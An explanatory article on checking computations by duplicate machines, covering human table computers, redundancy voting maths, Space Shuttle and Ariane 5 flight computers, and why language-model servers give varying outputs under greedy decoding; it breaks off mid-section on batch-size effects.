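# Checking a computer's output with an identical computer: duplicate systems, why they disagree, and what their agreement proves

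## What a second computation can and cannot show

Duplicate comparison means running the same computation on two machines and treating any difference between the results as a sign of error. Engineers use it in spacecraft computers and in data centres, where it can expose faulty chips, and researchers now propose using it to check what an AI company ran on its machines. A difference means that at least one result is wrong or that the two machines did not do exactly the same thing. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two machines can make the same mistake. People had this problem well before electronic machines existed, when computers were people employed to do calculations.

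### Human computers who agreed on a wrong number

In the 1790s the engineer Gaspard de Prony directed the calculation of an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the French government. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group used them to calculate starting numbers, and a much larger group of human computers filled in the rest by addition and subtraction. De Prony wrote in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that these workers needed only those two operations and legible handwriting. At least two of them calculated each number independently, and the organisers accepted it if the results matched.

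This account of the checking comes from *The calculating engine*, an article in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834. Project Gutenberg's edition names the mathematician Charles Babbage as its author, but the historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, attributes it to Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who was promoting Babbage's design for a calculating machine. According to Lardner, Prony often found that three or more human computers, working separately, had returned the same wrong number. Lardner gave no source for this, and Swade points out that he played up the errors in tables to entertain lecture audiences. The story about Prony is weak evidence by itself, but Lardner had better-documented cases.

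One of them began when the organisers of a survey of Ireland, who wanted very accurate logarithms, compared existing tables and found six errors common to several of them. A wider search found the same six errors in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six more from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set that did not appear to be a copy. The earliest table with the errors was Adriaan Vlacq's, published at Gouda in 1628, and Lardner concluded that the later compilers had copied from it, directly or through one another. Lardner thought one of the six errors arose when two loose pieces of type, a 4 and an 8, fell out during printing and the pressmen swapped them when putting them back. Sixteen later sets of tables stopped at seven decimals and so left out the wrong digit, which was in the eighth place, but their seventh digit was still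 wrong because the compilers had used the eighth to round it.

Babbage's table of logarithms shows the limits of comparison against errors like these. He checked the proofs, number by number, against tables by Callet, Hutton, Vega, Briggs, Gardner and Taylor. The last reading before the printer cast the plates found 32 errors, and further readings found eight more. In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, the table-maker Edward Sang later traced a wrong last digit in the logarithm of 52943 to a misprint in Vlacq, and found it in Babbage's table as well as in those of Taylor, Callet and Hutton. The comparison had found errors that were new in Babbage's proofs but missed this one, which the older tables shared.

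In the case of the star χ Cephei, three people made the same error without copying each other. Two of them separately computed the Astronomical Society's catalogue of stars, and Stratford compared their results. Both had the same wrong figures for χ Cephei's position, so Stratford did not notice the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error for other reasons, recomputed the position and got the same wrong figures. He noticed the slip only when he went over the work a second time. Lardner took this story from the Society's printed memoirs, and it is the best evidence in the article that separate workers can make exactly the same mistake.

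Two people working independently can make the same error, partly because people tend to slip at the same kind of step. Thomas Young supervised a comparison of Taylor's logarithms with a French manuscript that was certainly independent of them. It exposed nineteen errors in Taylor, eighteen of which were mistakes in carrying a digit from one column to the next. A shared procedure can also produce matching errors when nobody slips. Prony's computers built up each stretch of a table by repeatedly adding rounded differences, so the rounding errors grew along the stretch, and two people who followed the instructions perfectly could arrive at the same slightly wrong last digits. Errors can also come from the tables that the workers start with. Babbage remarked in a letter of 1822 that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors".

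Two results can match because of copying, because they share a source of data, or because two people independently made the same mistake. Checking who copied from whom addresses only the first cause. For the other two, Lardner advised having the separate computers use different methods, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of voting

A mismatch between two machines shows that something is wrong but not which result to use. Majority voting addresses this by running the computation on three or more machines. A voter, usually a simple circuit or program, accepts the result that most of them give.

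Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much this helps. Suppose each of three machines fails with probability p, and one machine's failure makes no difference to the chance that another fails. The vote goes wrong if exactly two machines fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails while the remaining machine works with probability p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. The total is

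3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each machine fails one time in a hundred, p is 0.01 and the vote is wrong with probability 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, about 34 times less often than a single machine. The benefit shrinks as the machines get worse. At p = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and above that the majority is more likely to be wrong than any single machine.

Lyons and Vanderkulk considered outputs of a single binary digit, where two wrong answers always agree. When the output is a long number, two machines that fail independently will usually produce different wrong numbers. The voter then finds no majority, so the system still fails, but the failure is visible. For long outputs, the formula therefore overstates the chance that a wrong answer goes unnoticed, provided that the failures really are independent.

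The χ Cephei case breaks that condition. A shared fault is present in every copy, so all copies give the same wrong result. Engineers also call this common-mode or common-cause failure. Suppose that each machine still fails one time in a hundred, but a tenth of those failures strike all three machines together. These shared failures have probability 0.001, and voting cannot correct them because all three machines give the same wrong result. Each machine fails separately with probability 0.009, so the probability that at least two do so is 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.00024. The total risk is about 0.00124. Voting now improves on a single machine only about eightfold, and shared failures account for four fifths of the remaining risk.

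A separate failure has to happen twice to defeat the vote, so its probability is squared, while a shared failure has to happen only once. If every machine becomes ten times more reliable and a tenth of failures are still shared, the probability that separate failures defeat the vote falls about a hundredfold, but the probability that a shared failure does so falls only tenfold. Adding machines does not help much either. Going from three to five lowers the total probability from 0.00124 to about 0.00101, and no number of identical machines will bring it below 0.001.

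How large the shared fraction is in practice is a matter of judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it beta, and describe a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that puts it between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units of safety systems and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for parts such as valves. With p still at 0.01, the consequences for a vote among three look like this:

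| Share of failures common to all three | Shared part | Separate part | Chance that the vote goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.00005 | 0.000295 | 0.000345 |
| 5 percent | 0.0005 | 0.000269 | 0.000769 |
| 10 percent | 0.001 | 0.000242 | 0.00124 |

The shared part exceeds the separate part once beta passes roughly 3 percent, or at a lower beta if the machines are more reliable. These figures are rough. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores look somewhat arbitrary, and the model makes the pessimistic assumption that a shared failure always takes out every machine. Design faults are a further difficulty because they are not random. If a program has a wrong line, every copy will fail whenever the input makes it run that line. Researchers have tested whether separately written programs avoid this problem, using 27 versions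 of one program.

These numbers also hold only if the voter is perfect. If a single voter fails one time in a thousand, it adds about 0.001 to the 0.000298 chance of failure and becomes the main cause of system failure. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed tripling the voters too, and splitting the computer into many small modules with a vote after each. For a computer with a 37 percent chance of finishing its job without a failure, they found that 67 tripled modules would raise that chance to 95 percent if the voting circuits worked with probability 0.999. The best possible figure was 98.8 percent, at about 1,000 modules. Beyond that point, additional voters cause more failures than they correct.

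### What "identical" has to cover

Duplicate comparison works best when only an error can make the outputs differ. This requires the two runs to match in five respects, because a difference in any of them can produce a disagreement without a fault.

- The design of the machine has to be the same. Apple's graphics processors replace certain extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain. They had to remove such differences in order to release a language model whose training anyone can repeat step by step.
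- The physical units should be the same too, though strictly they never are. Two chips of one design leave the factory slightly different, and here a disagreement may be a true alarm, since a defective chip can miscalculate without giving any warning.
- The program has to be the same down to the machine instructions. Given a × b + c, one compiler may pick an instruction that rounds once, and another may multiply and then add, which rounds twice. Software libraries count as part of the program: *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites measurements by Pham and colleagues in which a neural network's accuracy varied on identical hardware after a change of library version alone.
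- The input has to be the same, including the random numbers. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one draw three different random sequences from the same starting value, according to Donaghy and colleagues.
- The timing, or the order in which the machine carries out its operations, has to be the same. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of small tasks, called threads, at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025), which deals with astrophysical simulation, describes how a list of numbers can therefore get added up in a different order on every run.

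Timing can make a single machine produce different results from what the user regards as the same program and the same input. Programmers call this nondeterminism.

Rausand and Lundteigen list the properties that let one cause disable several units at once, including the same design, hardware, software, procedures and location. Making two computers the same in any of these ways removes a source of false alarms, but it also adds a way for both to be wrong together.

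### Why the order of addition matters

Unlike in school arithmetic, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum. Computers mostly work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Only some numbers fit this format exactly, so the machine rounds the result of nearly every operation to the nearest number that does.

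The 16-bit format common in AI work shows the effect clearly. The largest number it can hold is 65504, and near that size the numbers it can hold are 32 apart. Take the sum of 65504, −65504 and 1. A machine that starts from the left computes 65504 − 65504 = 0, then adds 1 and gets 1. A machine that starts from the right first computes −65504 + 1. The format can't hold the exact answer, −65503, so the machine rounds it to −65504, then adds 65504 and gets 0.

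(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 0

Both machines work correctly and followed the rules of the format at every step. The example is extreme because two large numbers cancel, so the answer depends entirely on the small part that rounding destroyed. In most sums, a change of order affects only the last few binary digits. But sums like this occur throughout an AI model, including in every matrix multiplication, and the order in which a machine adds up a long list, called the reduction order, differs between kinds of hardware. An ordinary processor may add the list from one end to the other, while a GPU divides it among thousands of lanes and then combines the partial sums.

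### Exact agreement or agreement within a tolerance

A checker comparing two results has to decide what counts as agreement. The strict choice is to require bit-identical results, which are equal in every binary digit. The alternative is to accept differences up to a set limit, called a tolerance.

An exact comparison can detect an error in even the last digit, and nobody has to decide how much difference to allow. But it also raises false alarms, because a harmless change in the order of addition looks the same as a fault. To use exact comparison, someone has to fix the order of every operation on both machines. Donaghy and colleagues did this across processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, which made the computation somewhat slower. They also warn that the "deterministic mode" in common AI software is not enough. It makes one machine repeat its own results, but a different model of GPU may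 still produce different ones.

Allowing a tolerance can eliminate false alarms, but any error smaller than the tolerance passes. *DTX* (2026), a design for a chip that trains AI models, argues for deriving the tolerance from the mathematics of rounding and comparing the chip's result with a more precise calculation done elsewhere. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding. If a machine adds K numbers one after another, the total error is at most about (K − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, the factor K − 1 shrinks to log₂K, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the first bound is about 0.06 and the second about 0.0006. A checker who applied the first bound to a machine that adds in pairs would let through errors up to about a hundred times larger than rounding could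 explain. Even with the right bound, a small fault can go undetected, because the bound describes the worst case and actual rounding errors are usually well below it.

Tolerances also complicate voting. Suppose three machines return 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, and the tolerance is 0.05. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree, so the voter needs another rule to determine the majority. Bit-for-bit comparison avoids this problem, because two results that each equal a third also equal each other.

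A tolerance allows a chip's result to be compared with one from a different system. The more precise calculation that *DTX* calls for can run on another kind of machine and add the numbers in another order, so it need not share the chip's design faults. If such a fault shifts the result by more than the tolerance, the comparison will reveal it, whereas a second chip of the same design would return the same wrong number, bit for bit.

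## Identical flight computers: the Space Shuttle and Ariane 5

The Space Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. During launch, re-entry and landing, four of them, called the redundant set, ran the same program at the same time and held bit-identical data. NASA wanted the vehicle to stay fully operational after one failure and to return safely after a second. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that a vote takes three machines, so the Shuttle needed four to still be able to vote after the first failure. Garman was deputy chief of the division responsible for the Shuttle's software.

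To handle failures, the Saturn V rocket's computer had three copies of each internal module. The Skylab space station had one active computer and one on standby, and took up to 2.75 seconds to switch between them. That was too slow for the Shuttle, which had to recover from a failure in less than a second during the critical phases of flight. Its designers also had to use standard computers, so they compared the outputs of whole machines instead of building checking circuits into each one. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes the method IBM developed.

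### Why healthy computers drift apart

The scheme depended on the premise that identical computers will produce identical outputs if they receive identical inputs and carry out identical instructions in the same sequence, as Cox (2007) explains in *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*. On a spacecraft, engineers have to ensure that both conditions hold.

The Shuttle had several copies of most sensors, and no two gyroscopes or accelerometers give exactly the same reading. If each computer read only its own sensors, the four computers would start from slightly different numbers. The differences can then grow, because a navigation program adds up its readings over time. If two computers receive accelerations that differ by 0.01 metres per second squared, after 100 seconds their estimates of speed differ by 1 metre per second and their estimates of position by 50 metres. The computers would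 then send different commands to the engines and control surfaces, although none of them was faulty.

To prevent this, the designers let every computer receive every reading. The sensors were spread over several data lines, called buses, and each computer controlled some buses and could receive data on the others. NASA's *Data Processing* gives the example of computer 1 requesting a reading from gyroscope 1 on bus 1. Computers 2, 3 and 4 received the reply on the same bus at the same moment. All four then had the full set of readings, and they applied the same rule to choose a value, such as taking the middle one of three. If one computer received a garbled message and the others received it intact, it would calculate from different data. The computers therefore exchanged reports on each transfer, so that they all accepted it or all rejected it.

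Clocks caused a similar problem. Garman's example is an instruction to fire explosive charges on the first cycle after 3:00. If one computer reads its clock as 3:00.001 and another reads 2:59.999, the first fires at once and the second fires a cycle later. The programmers therefore avoided using clock readings for such decisions. The operating system kept a queue of start times for upcoming tasks, and the program used the first entry as the current time. Hundreds of tasks started every second, so this entry was only slightly ahead of the real time, and it was the same in all four computers. The 1981 launch delay began with this use of the queue to tell the time.

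The computers could also do their work in different orders. The Shuttle's main program was priority-driven, so an urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one. If the interruption came slightly earlier in one computer than in another, one might use a number before a second task had updated it, and the other might use it afterwards. To prevent this, the programmers inserted synchronisation points wherever the computer might switch tasks. At each point, a computer stopped, sent a code to the others over three signal lines, and waited for the same code from them. If one computer did not send the right code within a set time, the others treated it as failed and carried on. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts the interval between these checks at 3 to 4 milliseconds. According to Garman, synchronisation used about 6 percent of the computers' capacity.

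Sklaroff notes that a simpler program, in which every task has a fixed slot in a repeating cycle, needs only one synchronisation point per cycle. The Shuttle's programmers accepted the extra complexity of a priority-driven program because it copes better with overload by postponing minor tasks when it runs out of time.

### Comparing outputs and voting

With inputs and timing under control, a difference between outputs was good evidence of a fault. In every computing cycle, each computer added its critical commands into a single number, the compare word, and sent it to the others. Each computer then compared the words it received with its own, bit by bit. After two successive mismatches with the same machine, it voted against that machine. A separate circuit in every computer counted the votes against it. Two votes marked the computer as failed and lit a warning on the crew's panel. Because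 the computers sent one sum instead of every command, the comparison used less than 0.2 percent of the processor's capacity. The test would miss errors that cancelled each other in the sum, but Sklaroff rated its coverage as nearly total.

The designers used a circuit for the count because they did not want to rely on a faulty computer to report its own failure. They left the comparison to software. A computer too damaged to compare numbers correctly would probably also send wrong commands, and the other three would then vote against it.

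A second vote took place outside the computers, in the actuators that moved the Shuttle's control surfaces. Each actuator had four channels, each taking commands from a different computer, and the forces from the channels added together. One wrong channel pushed against three correct ones, and a pressure sensor detected the mismatch and bypassed the wrong channel. A faulty computer could therefore send wrong commands for many cycles without moving the surface the wrong way. This meant the software could wait for a second mismatch before voting, so the crew did not lose a computer to a single glitch. NASA could also leave the decision to silence a failed computer to the crew, who could choose whether the cut-off should be automatic.

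After a first failure, three computers remained and could still outvote a second one that failed. After the second failure, the two survivors could only compare their outputs, so each had to test itself to determine which was wrong. If each computer has a small probability p of failing and self-tests identify a fraction c of failures, the chance that one of the two fails is about 2p, and the chance that one fails without being identified is about 2p(1 − c). This equals p, the risk of flying with one computer, when c is one half. If self-tests identify fewer than half of failures, adding the second computer increases the risk. For a typical mission, Sklaroff found that perfect self-tests would make the loss of the whole set 5.5 times less likely than tests that identified half of failures.

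IBM's tests for the central processor did better than half, although these figures leave out memory and the power supply:

| Self-test | Share of critical processor hardware covered | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in error circuits | 36.9 percent | none |
| With a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the program stops resetting it | 68.5 percent | 0.005 ms |
| With a short test program as well | 88.7 percent | 0.15 ms |
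| With a long test program as well | 96.8 percent | 1.3 ms |

The long program took too much time and memory to run in flight, so NASA used it to check a computer before it joined the set. Self-tests can miss a fault. On 17 June 1977, for example, during checks before a test flight, both processors in computer 3 stopped, and the built-in circuits gave no error signal. Engineers could not reproduce the failure and never found the cause, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Computers and Avionics*.

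Even a momentary fault could put a computer out of step with the others until the crew reloaded it, because the wrong number stayed in memory and later calculations used it. Sklaroff considered a case with two temporary failures for every permanent one. If crews never restored a computer, missions would lose the whole set 16 times as often as they would with continual restoration. Restoring computers only during quiet periods in orbit would reduce that to 1.6 times as often, so NASA could avoid the difficult job of adding a computer to the set during launch or re-entry.

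### A fifth computer with different software

These measures dealt with faults in a single computer. All four computers ran the same software, so they would share any programming error in it, and a vote among them could not reveal it. The Shuttle's main program for the first orbital flight had more than 400,000 words of code. Terry Humphrey and Charles Price of NASA estimated that testing every combination of its decision points would have taken over 10,000 years of computer time.

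At first, the fifth computer handled only non-critical work. NASA changed this after an outside panel reviewed plans for the approach and landing tests, in which crews would glide the Shuttle down from an aircraft. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the panel objected to flying without a backup because the synchronisation scheme was complex and the crew had no direct manual control, whereas Apollo astronauts had been able to bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters themselves.

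In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price list three options that NASA considered. The first was to add more checks to the main program, but the designers thought they had already included every practical one. The second was to have an isolated team write a complete second version, which would cost too much and would duplicate functions that a backup did not need. NASA chose the third, a smaller program that could take over during ascent or descent and bring the Shuttle to a safe orbit or a landing. IBM had written the primary software in Houston. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle, led the work on the backup in California, and Draper Laboratories and the software company Intermetrics wrote large parts of it.

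The primary and backup programs had different operating systems and mostly different programmers. But they ran on the same model of computer and shared the same requirements, programming language and compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The backup thus gave some protection against a mistake by an IBM programmer, but much less against a wrong requirement or a faulty compiler. In one ground test, the primary and backup results matched closely, but both were wrong. The backup team had been reusing the primary team's data to save money. Chevers reports that the error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but the backup team did more of its own analysis afterwards.

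Comparing two different programs also proved laborious. For the landing tests, Rockwell and Intermetrics compared the flight computer's results with those of a simulation on the ground, and allowed only the last two bits of each 32-bit word to differ. When the backup grew to almost 100,000 words for orbital flight, results from different laboratories sometimes differed so much that engineers could not tell whether they came from the same program. A main cause was that as many as five or six versions of the starting data were in use at once. The engineers had to explain every discrepancy, and at first they did not know which small differences were harmless and which pointed to a coding error.

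In flight, the backup took no part in the primary computers' voting. It picked up the sensor data they requested and kept its own running calculation of the Shuttle's position and speed. Only an astronaut could hand control to it, by pressing a button on a hand controller, and there was no way to switch back. The backup sent no software-generated data to the primary computers. It did need some data from them, which it checked by voting on the four computers' copies and rejecting implausible values. If it detected an unexpected data request on a bus, it stopped taking data from that bus, so that failing primary computers could not corrupt it.

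### The launch attempt of 10 April 1981

This last precaution stopped the countdown for the first orbital flight. The four primary computers had been running for almost 30 hours when, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew and technicians switched on the backup. It did not synchronise with the other four. IBM's engineers examined the primary computers' memory and found the error there, although most people had assumed that the backup was at fault.

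Garman traces it to the moment when technicians switched on the first primary computer. Its program calculated a start time for its repeating tasks so that they would line up with the telemetry, the measurements that the Shuttle sent to the ground. This required the current time, which the program normally took from the queue of upcoming tasks. The first computer had no tasks yet, so the program checked whether the queue was empty and, if so, read the computer's clock.

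About two years before the flight, programmers had added a routine that prepared the data buses and ran before this calculation. The routine contained a short delay that placed an entry in the queue. From then on the queue was never empty, and the program used the time of this entry, which was slightly in the future, as the current time. At first the gap was too small to matter. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay to fix an unrelated problem, which created a 1 in 67 chance that the calculated start time would fall before the supposed current time when the first computer was turned on.

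When a start time had already passed, the operating system moved it to the next cycle. This time, that made nearly all of the primary set's work one cycle late. A few tasks, including the one that checked for commands from Mission Control, took their start time from elsewhere and stayed on schedule. The backup had set its timing by the late tasks, so requests for data from the tasks that were on schedule appeared one cycle early to the backup. It treated them as a sign of failure and stopped taking data from the buses involved, which also carried readings from flight control sensors.

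The four primary computers agreed throughout because they all had the same timing, so comparing them would never have exposed the error. It would have lasted until someone restarted the computers. The backup did expose the error, which was harmless on its own. Chevers writes that the mission could have flown safely and that the backup would have corrected itself if the crew had needed it, though engineers took several days to establish this.

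The backup had also contributed to the delay. It ran each task in a fixed time slot, while the primary program ran tasks by priority, so the backup could follow the primary only if the primary's requests came at predictable times. IBM's programmers therefore tied most of the primary's repeating tasks to a common cycle counter late in development. They left out a few tasks that did not seem to need the change, and those tasks appeared to run early. The mismatch would not have stopped the launch if there had been no backup to detect it. Garman reports that people on the project still debated whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable than it would have been if the primary software had matured without it.

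Engineers cleared the problem on Friday night by switching the computers off and on again. They could not have done this that morning, because the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle on the launch pad. The Shuttle took off on Sunday, about eight hours before an IBM analyst worked out why the start time had seemed to be in the past. The same fault had apparently appeared in a laboratory about four months earlier. The odds of the fault occurring were 1 in 67, so a second attempt would usually work, and testers could easily blame the first failure on their equipment.

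NASA had planned to drop the backup after the test flights but kept it because engineers were still finding errors in the primary software. That software changed for every mission, and the number of error reports fell only gradually. By 1996, no crew had needed to use the backup.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket also had duplicate guidance equipment, but no differently programmed backup. Its two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, had identical hardware and software. Each contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. One unit was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby. If the active unit failed, the rocket's on-board computer was to switch to the standby immediately, provided the standby was working. A unit that detected an error reported its own failure and shut down, so the switch did not depend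 on comparing the two units' results.

Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs it from telemetry and from the memory of both units, which searchers recovered from the swamp and savanna near the launch site. The times below are measured from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, and the lift-off time is derived from ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

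| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | Both units enter flight mode, and an alignment routine begins a 50-second run |
| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| About 36.7 s | A number conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| Up to one 72-millisecond cycle later | The same conversion fails in the active unit, which also shuts down |
| Immediately afterwards | The on-board computer treats diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swivels the engine nozzles to their limits |
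| About 39 s | The rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |

The conversion turned a 64-bit floating-point number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose horizontal speed built up more slowly, so the number had always fitted. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, and the conversion produced an error in both units.

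The on-board computer could not switch to the standby, which had already failed in the previous data cycle. A standby that started later would not have helped for long, because it would have performed the same conversion on nearly the same speed value. A third or fourth identical unit would also have failed, because the flight path triggered the fault in every copy.

The faulty routine had no purpose by then. It aligned the sensors before launch and gave meaningful results only while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, engineers let it keep running after lift-off so that they could restart a briefly interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the software would stay the same.

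An analysis for this kind of error had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and the developers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Nobody tested the unit against that trajectory, and simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

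The error led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required a unit to stop its processor after any exception, an error that interrupts a program. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy, but a software error shuts down both. The board described the result as the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". It suggested that the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

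ESA therefore committed to switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, preventing a detected fault from shutting down the processor, and testing the units on simulated trajectories. These corrections did not include a second version of the software. A second version might have avoided the unprotected conversion, but programmers working from the same specification would still have had no Ariane 5 trajectory to check against and an instruction to shut down the processor on any exception.

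### The A320 event of October 2025

A more recent case may involve both a random fault and a design fault. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control pitch and roll.

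The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) has made the only official remark on how these two computers interacted. According to preliminary data in its *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and this "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The airline's report to the US regulator, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and technicians replaced it.

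After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that strong radiation from the Sun could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory without damaging the chip. This happens regularly in orbit. After NASA fitted the Shuttle's computers with a new type of memory in 1991, researchers analysed 1,400 such upsets. The computers swept their whole memory every 1.67 seconds, detecting and correcting the flipped bits.

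The US safety board's account does not mention radiation. It reports that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify one version of the computer, L104, before the next flight. The remedy was to install version L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) describes the software fix as essentially the reversal of a recent update. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order affected about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

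Radiation and software design could both have played a part. A flipped bit would normally affect one computer, and a healthy duplicate should be able to take over. Every computer running the same software, however, would share a design that let corrupted data reach the elevator. The official accounts do not describe such a sequence. They do not establish whether radiation struck this aircraft's computers, whether it corrupted data in one ELAC or both, whether the two computers' outputs differed, or which computer was in control when the nose dropped. They also do not establish whether any switchover was a response to the movement or part of its cause.

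## Why one AI server gives the same prompt different answers

The Shuttle's programmers controlled inputs and timing so that working computers would produce identical bits. Most servers that run language models have no such controls by default, and even a single server can give different answers to the same prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The software usually picks the next token at random, favouring those with high logits. Users can turn this randomness off by setting the temperature to zero. The software then always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

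### One prompt, 80 texts

In September 2025, for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They used greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". No text appeared more than 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged from one another later.

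Rounding can cause such a split when two tokens have nearly the same logit. Suppose the logits are 20.03 for "Queens" and 20.00 for "New", and adding numbers in a different order can move each by up to 0.02. In one run "Queens" might fall to 20.01 while "New" rises to 20.02, so the model writes "New York City". If no logit moves by more than e, the choice can change only when the leading token is ahead by 2e or less.

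Ties this close are uncommon. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran five models on maths and programming problems and compared the results with a reference run that always added numbers in the same order. The chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps, counting only steps before the two texts had diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of maths problems, the rate was 0.48 percent. At steps where this model's choice changed, an average of 2.24 tokens were within 0.5 of the highest logit, including the top token, compared with 1.12 at ordinary steps.

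One changed token can make the rest of an answer different, because the model calculates each new token from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again under normal load, with 512 tokens of output each time. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

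Rounding differences do not seem to build up before a token changes. Chu and colleagues compared the intermediate results a model stores for all the text so far with those of the reference run. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed small and steady until a token changed, then jumped more than 40-fold.

Server load can change the answer as well as the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The model's overall score stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, so the score alone would not show that individual answers depended on the load.

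### Threads that finish in random order

A common explanation is that a GPU's threads finish in an unpredictable order, as in the astrophysical simulation described earlier. This order can change a sum only if the program uses atomic additions, which let many processor cores add their results to a shared total as they finish.

If this were the cause, repeating a calculation on an otherwise idle GPU should also produce different results. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, and every result was bit-identical to the first.

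The kernels that do this work, small programs that each perform one operation on the GPU, rarely require atomic additions. When a server handles many requests at once, each core can add up a whole list by itself. When there are fewer lists than cores, several cores can share a list in a fixed pattern. For example, five cores might each add 20 of 100 numbers, and one core then adds the five partial sums in a set order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's forward pass, which turns the text so far into logits, normally contains no atomic additions. A common method for one step of training does use them.

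Cankaya (2026) tested a range of models in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Repeated runs gave identical bits, even across different cards of the same type, as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each calculation stayed the same. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to small whole numbers. Cankaya traced the variation to one kernel that used atomic additions, and Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results again with a different kernel for the same compressed weights. LoRA, a method of customising a model with small extra matrices, may be another exception. According to *Batch Invariance*, in the documentation for the widely used serving program vLLM, vLLM's deterministic mode replaces atomic additions in the LoRA code.

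### Server load changes the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab identified the cause as the changing number of requests that a server processes together. Servers group requests into batches to make much better use of a GPU. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when they finish, so its size can change from one token to the next. Kernels use different strategies for different batch sizes, and these strategies add up the numbers in different orders.

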